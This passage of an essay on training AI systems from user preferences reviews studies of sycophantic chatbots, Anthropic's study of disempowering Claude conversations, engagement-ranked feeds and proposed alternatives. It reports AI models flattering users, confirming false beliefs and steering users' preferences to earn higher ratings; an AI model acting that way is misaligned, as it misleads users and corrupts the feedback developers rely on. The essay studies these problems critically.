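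Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering chatbot or reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

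| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

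People who received flattery were less willing to apologize or make amends, and they rated the advice more highly. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. A warm tone did not change participants' judgments about the conflict. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

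The live chats are the most realistic part of the study and the hardest to interpret. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had already decided that the person was in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chats, and the critical chatbot disapproved of users whether or not they deserved it. Some of those who refused to apologize may not have been in the wrong. The live chats show that a chatbot can change what people think of their own conduct in a single conversation, but not that the flattered users ended up with the wrong opinion. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

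These results don't refute the measure view, even though people gave higher ratings to advice that may have lost them a friend. A rating measures only the user's attitude to the reply, and the user has attitudes to other things too. Suppose a man likes a flattering reply at a strength of 2 and, because of it, loses a friendship he favors at a strength of 6. On the measure view, he is 4 units worse off. As with Heathwood's craving for a cherry pie that would make him ill, satisfying one desire frustrates stronger ones. A holder of the measure view should object to training on ratings because they leave out most of what the person cares about.

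When a user asks an AI system about a conflict with someone, the other person also has something at stake but doesn't get to rate the reply. For a welfarist, a reply that pleases the user but deprives the other person of a deserved apology could make the outcome worse, even if it makes the user better off.

### Users who hand over their judgment

In the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and checked a sample of the classifications against human judgments.

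The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A single conversation rarely reveals what someone's real values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm that a user's relatives are spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to send.

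Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 percent of those about software.

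To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three kinds: distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it, gave ratings well below average. The second result is partly due to the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The first is more worrying. People who regret a message know that something has gone wrong, but people who have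 come to believe in a conspiracy usually don't, and most of those in the study went on believing it.

Asking for ratings later has limited benefits for a developer. A month's delay would give people time to regret a message, so their ratings would become better evidence about the advice. The delay would improve ratings much less from people who still held a false belief after the month.

The study can't show that users preferred these replies to better ones, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also be unusual. A high rating may sometimes reflect what Sharma and colleagues call a robust human desire to defer. Wanting someone else to decide need not be a mistake. They point out that children rightly defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to give up authority. They count deference as disempowering only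 if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values.

They also tested a preference model, also called a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. A model trained on broader standards than users' approval therefore didn't share the apparent bias in the raw ratings, but it didn't protect against disempowering replies either. The AI grader that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

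### A feed ranked by what people say they want

Social media companies have mostly relied on what people do instead of what they say. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the results with what users said they wanted to see.

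In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order. They said how each one made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's algorithm favored angry and divisive tweets. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here is a typical amount of variation among the most recent tweets.) Users said they wanted the selected tweets only very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A company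 that looked only at time spent would therefore have missed that users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less.

The researchers then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, so asking people what they wanted corrected much of what engagement ranking had got wrong.

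However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The two feeds also had similar effects on how users felt about each side. People evidently mind hostility less when it is aimed at their opponents, so a feed built on their preferences will keep showing it to them.

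Milli and colleagues also made a small change to how the feed broke ties, which were common with about twenty tweets and so few possible scores. The first version broke them at random. When the researchers instead favored tweets without hostility toward the other side, the feed contained much less of that hostility than Twitter's and did not show users more tweets from their own side.

This version resembles the condition view more than the measure view. When a user says yes to more than ten tweets, each yes only makes a tweet eligible, and another standard picks among the eligible ones. That standard has a role partly because the survey was so crude. If users had rated tweets from 1 to 100, there would have been few ties, and their ratings would have almost entirely determined which tweets were picked.

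The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

### Changing the preference instead of the service

A system scored on users' preferences can raise its score by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want to match what it provides. The system doesn't have to plan either one, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores.

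Suppose a companion chatbot gradually shifts a user's interest from a friend to itself. In the earlier notation, the friendship has g = 8, and the user's attitude to it falls from 2 to 0. Chatting with the companion has g = 2, and the user's attitude to it rises from 2 to 6. Later the friendship ends because the user no longer makes an effort to maintain it. The table shows the combined value to the user of the friendship and the chatting at each stage.

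| How value is calculated | Before the change | After the change | After the friendship ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure view, using current preferences | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Measure view, using the original preferences | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Condition view | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence view (attitudes don't affect value) | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The user ends up better off only in the first row, where losing the friend doesn't count as a loss. A developer who trains on current ratings is using that row. The second row avoids the problem by using the user's old preferences, but it would also leave out a change that the user had good reason to make, such as coming to love music after a few lessons. As with Voorhoeve's artist who might become a banker, the measure view doesn't specify which preferences to use.

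The condition view makes the companion's influence look bad in this example, but it can encourage influence in other cases. A system scored by this view could earn a large reward by giving people a faint liking for something, as the pill did for Judith, the indifferent violinist. Dworkin refused to count endorsement that comes from brainwashing, and a developer could count an attitude only if the user would keep it after learning how the system had shaped it. The developer would then need to know how each attitude arose as well as what it is.

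If expressed preferences are evidence of value, influencing them doesn't change the value of what people prefer, such as a friendship, but it can ruin the evidence. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are good. At first, users approve of 80 percent of the good replies and 40 percent of the bad ones, so a thumbs-up raises the chance that a reply is good from 50 to 67 percent. After training, the chatbot is so agreeable that users approve of 95 percent of the good replies and 90 percent of the bad ones. Its approval rate has risen from 60 to 92.5 percent, although its replies are no better. A thumbs-up now raises the chance that a reply is good only from 50 to 51 percent, so the developer can learn almost nothing from it.

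A thumbs-down is still informative in this example. Of the replies that receive one, 75 percent are bad before the training and 67 percent afterward, though users give far fewer thumbs-downs. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and suggests that developers should trust complaints more than praise.

It is uncertain how much real systems change people's preferences. Cheng and colleagues measured opinions just after a conversation, so the effects may have faded later. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found that ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. But they note that an algorithm gradually influences which accounts people follow and what other users write to get attention. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few people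 for a few months would miss most of this influence.

A developer can't solve the problem by forbidding an AI system to influence what users want, because good advice does that too. The developer needs a way to distinguish changes caused by good reasons from changes caused by pressure or flattery, and a record of what the user preferred before and after doesn't contain that information.

### Alternatives to training on preferences

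Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an assistant ought to understand the evaluation behind a preference. Preferences also change, and they conflict across contexts. Someone who wants to be left alone at work may want company on Sunday, and telling an assistant to do what this person prefers doesn't settle which wish it should act on when it plans their week.

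"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, as a good doctor or accountant does, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. For a general-purpose system, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system, including people who don't use it, would negotiate these standards. Learning from preferences would still have a place in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A preference could then measure value when, for example, a user is choosing between two layouts for a report. In most other cases it would be evidence of what the person values, and it could also count as permission if the agreed standard for assistants included following a user's instructions.

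One proposal is that an AI system should do what a good assistant would do. This explains why it shouldn't flatter people even if they like it, since a good assistant doesn't. But the proposal depends heavily on what "good" means. People who disagree about whether friendship benefits someone who doesn't want it may also disagree about whether a good assistant would bring up friendship again with that person. They would need to agree on that before the standard could guide the assistant.

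Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the complaint about preferences to institutions in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A user's wish for real connection becomes a platform's count of daily users, then advertisers' count of views, and finally a quarterly revenue figure, with some of the original wish lost at each step. They think preferences are too flexible to stop this, because a preference can come from a value, a passing fad, social pressure or an addiction. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents.

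Like other critics of informed preferences, they argue that preferences can't settle what counts as being fully informed. They add that even asking people what they prefer requires a theory of value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to choose from. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know that a choice between honesty and kindness would be revealing.

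Their alternative is "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about, why they care about it, and how their values support each other. Such a model would distinguish values from tastes and compulsions. It would also distinguish changes of mind that the person would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant works out that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The assistant has to treat the user's stated preferences as evidence and combine them with the user's reasons.

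If thick models worked, they would separate a companion chatbot's influence from a user's own change of heart, which training on ratings does not do. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also say that their approach imposes no single vision of the good life. That is hard to guarantee, because whoever decides which wishes count as values and which as compulsions will sometimes overrule the user.

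The August 2026 survey by Smart and colleagues shows that common practice is far from either proposal. Most of the papers it covers use preferences in place of values, 87 percent rely on maximizing some measure of utility, and 91 percent don't specify whose values they mean. The survey also reports that 53 percent treat values as unchanging, but this figure is weak because the people who classified the papers agreed on that question only 51 percent of the time.

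Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on psychology and anthropology, and to study values as something communities hold and revise together. They consider a choice between two replies weak evidence at best, because it takes the individual out of the setting that gives the choice its meaning. They also object to the growing practice of replacing human raters with AI models, which removes even that evidence. Their criticism of the measure view is clear, but they offer no replacement formula and give an assistant little help in deciding how to respond to a particular user's request.

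Another response is to ask people directly whether a system understands what matters to them. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a 13-item questionnaire to do this and tested it on more than 800 people. They imagine an assistant whose user has always refused students' requests for extensions. When a student asks for one after a family emergency, the assistant follows that pattern and refuses, although the user would have agreed this time. A questionnaire might reveal this failure, which a record of past choices would miss.

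Hegemann and colleagues treat preferences as evidence about values but not as interchangeable with them. But their questionnaire measures perceived alignment, and people's perceptions can also mislead. Participants in the flattery experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they had filled in this questionnaire, they might well have scored the sycophantic chatbot higher than the critical one.

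### What developers write down

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes what users ask for from the goals behind the request and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. It says Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. In this respect, Anthropic treats a stated preference as evidence of what the user wants.

The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term flourishing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is a mistake, Claude can object but should then do it the programmer's way. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. In these cases, the person's preference gives Claude permission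 to help but doesn't show that the help is good for them. When someone relies on Claude, the test is whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to Railton's appeal to what people would want if they were better informed.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar structure. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI writes that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. When a user's instruction seems to conflict with their broader aims, the assistant should generally point this out and respect the user's final decision. The instruction is both evidence of the user's aims, which the assistant can question, and permission to go ahead.

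Neither document makes approval the measure of a user's good, but training can do so anyway. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI explained at the time that it teaches its models to apply the Spec's principles partly by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Those ratings can reward the flattery that the Spec discourages, so how much the Spec's guidance affects the model depends on the reward formula.

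Edelman and colleagues criticize such documents for a different reason. Ordinary language doesn't force developers to specify what a value is or how values relate, so they have to keep patching vague principles as new cases come up. "Respect autonomy" and "care about well-being" are both reasonable instructions, but they conflict in the cases where an assistant needs guidance. Anthropic's statement that Claude should usually lean toward autonomy is more useful than either principle alone.

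### The case for strong deference

Developers may be wrong about what is good for their users, which is one reason assistants shouldn't often disregard what users say they want, even if people approve of advice that harms them. Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge or friendship benefits people who don't care about it. Even a developer with the right theory would know little about a particular user's life. For example, if a company hoping to protect friendships made its chatbot as critical as the one in the live chats of the flattery experiments, the chatbot would talk some people into apologizing to someone who had mistreated them.

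When a developer decides for all users, a mistake also affects all of them at once. Suppose that 1,000 users each decide whether to accept a kind of help that is either good or bad for all of them, and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of deciding correctly. About 200 will get it wrong. If the developer decides for everyone and has an 85 percent chance of being right, the expected number of mistakes falls to 150. But there is a 15 percent chance that all 1,000 users get the wrong outcome, and no one will have made a different choice that might reveal the error.

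Overriding users would also concentrate power, since a handful of companies would decide which wishes to take seriously for a large part of the population. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to consult assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals, so those decisions could affect the most personal parts of people's lives. A company that gained from keeping users online could describe almost any steering as concern for their well-being. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces users' value judgments with its own risks disempowering them "however well-intentioned" it is. Pragmatic subjectivists ask officials for similar restraint.

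Deferring to users doesn't remove the developer's power, though. The company still chooses what to ask users, which replies they can compare and what the system does if they say nothing. It must also decide which of a user's statements to follow. Some users in the Anthropic study asked Claude what to say, sent the message it wrote, and then said "it wasn't me". An assistant that only did as it was told would have helped them send messages they immediately regretted.

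The case for deference is strongest for decisions about what an assistant may do for, or to, a particular person. If someone refuses help, the refusal can settle the matter even if the help would have been good for them, just as a patient's refusal settles whether a surgeon may operate. The evidence about flattery concerns a different question, whether approval shows that a reply was good. A developer can respect every refusal without rewarding a model for every thumbs-up. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it didn't override anyone's request, but it stopped treating a liking for agreeable replies as a reason to produce more of them.

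Candor is also compatible with deference. An honest answer to "am I crazy?" responds to what the user asked and leaves them free to reject it. Deference is harder to justify when someone explicitly asks only for reassurance, or when doing what they want would harm other people. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, so one person's wishes can't be the only consideration. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for users in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come before their empowerment.

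In the friendship example, the assistant could mention once that the user's worst months came when they were out of touch with the friend, and ask whether something about the offer had bothered them. If the user still refused, the assistant could drop the subject without having to conclude that the friendship was worthless to them. The developer could avoid counting the user's relief at being left alone as proof that leaving them alone was best.
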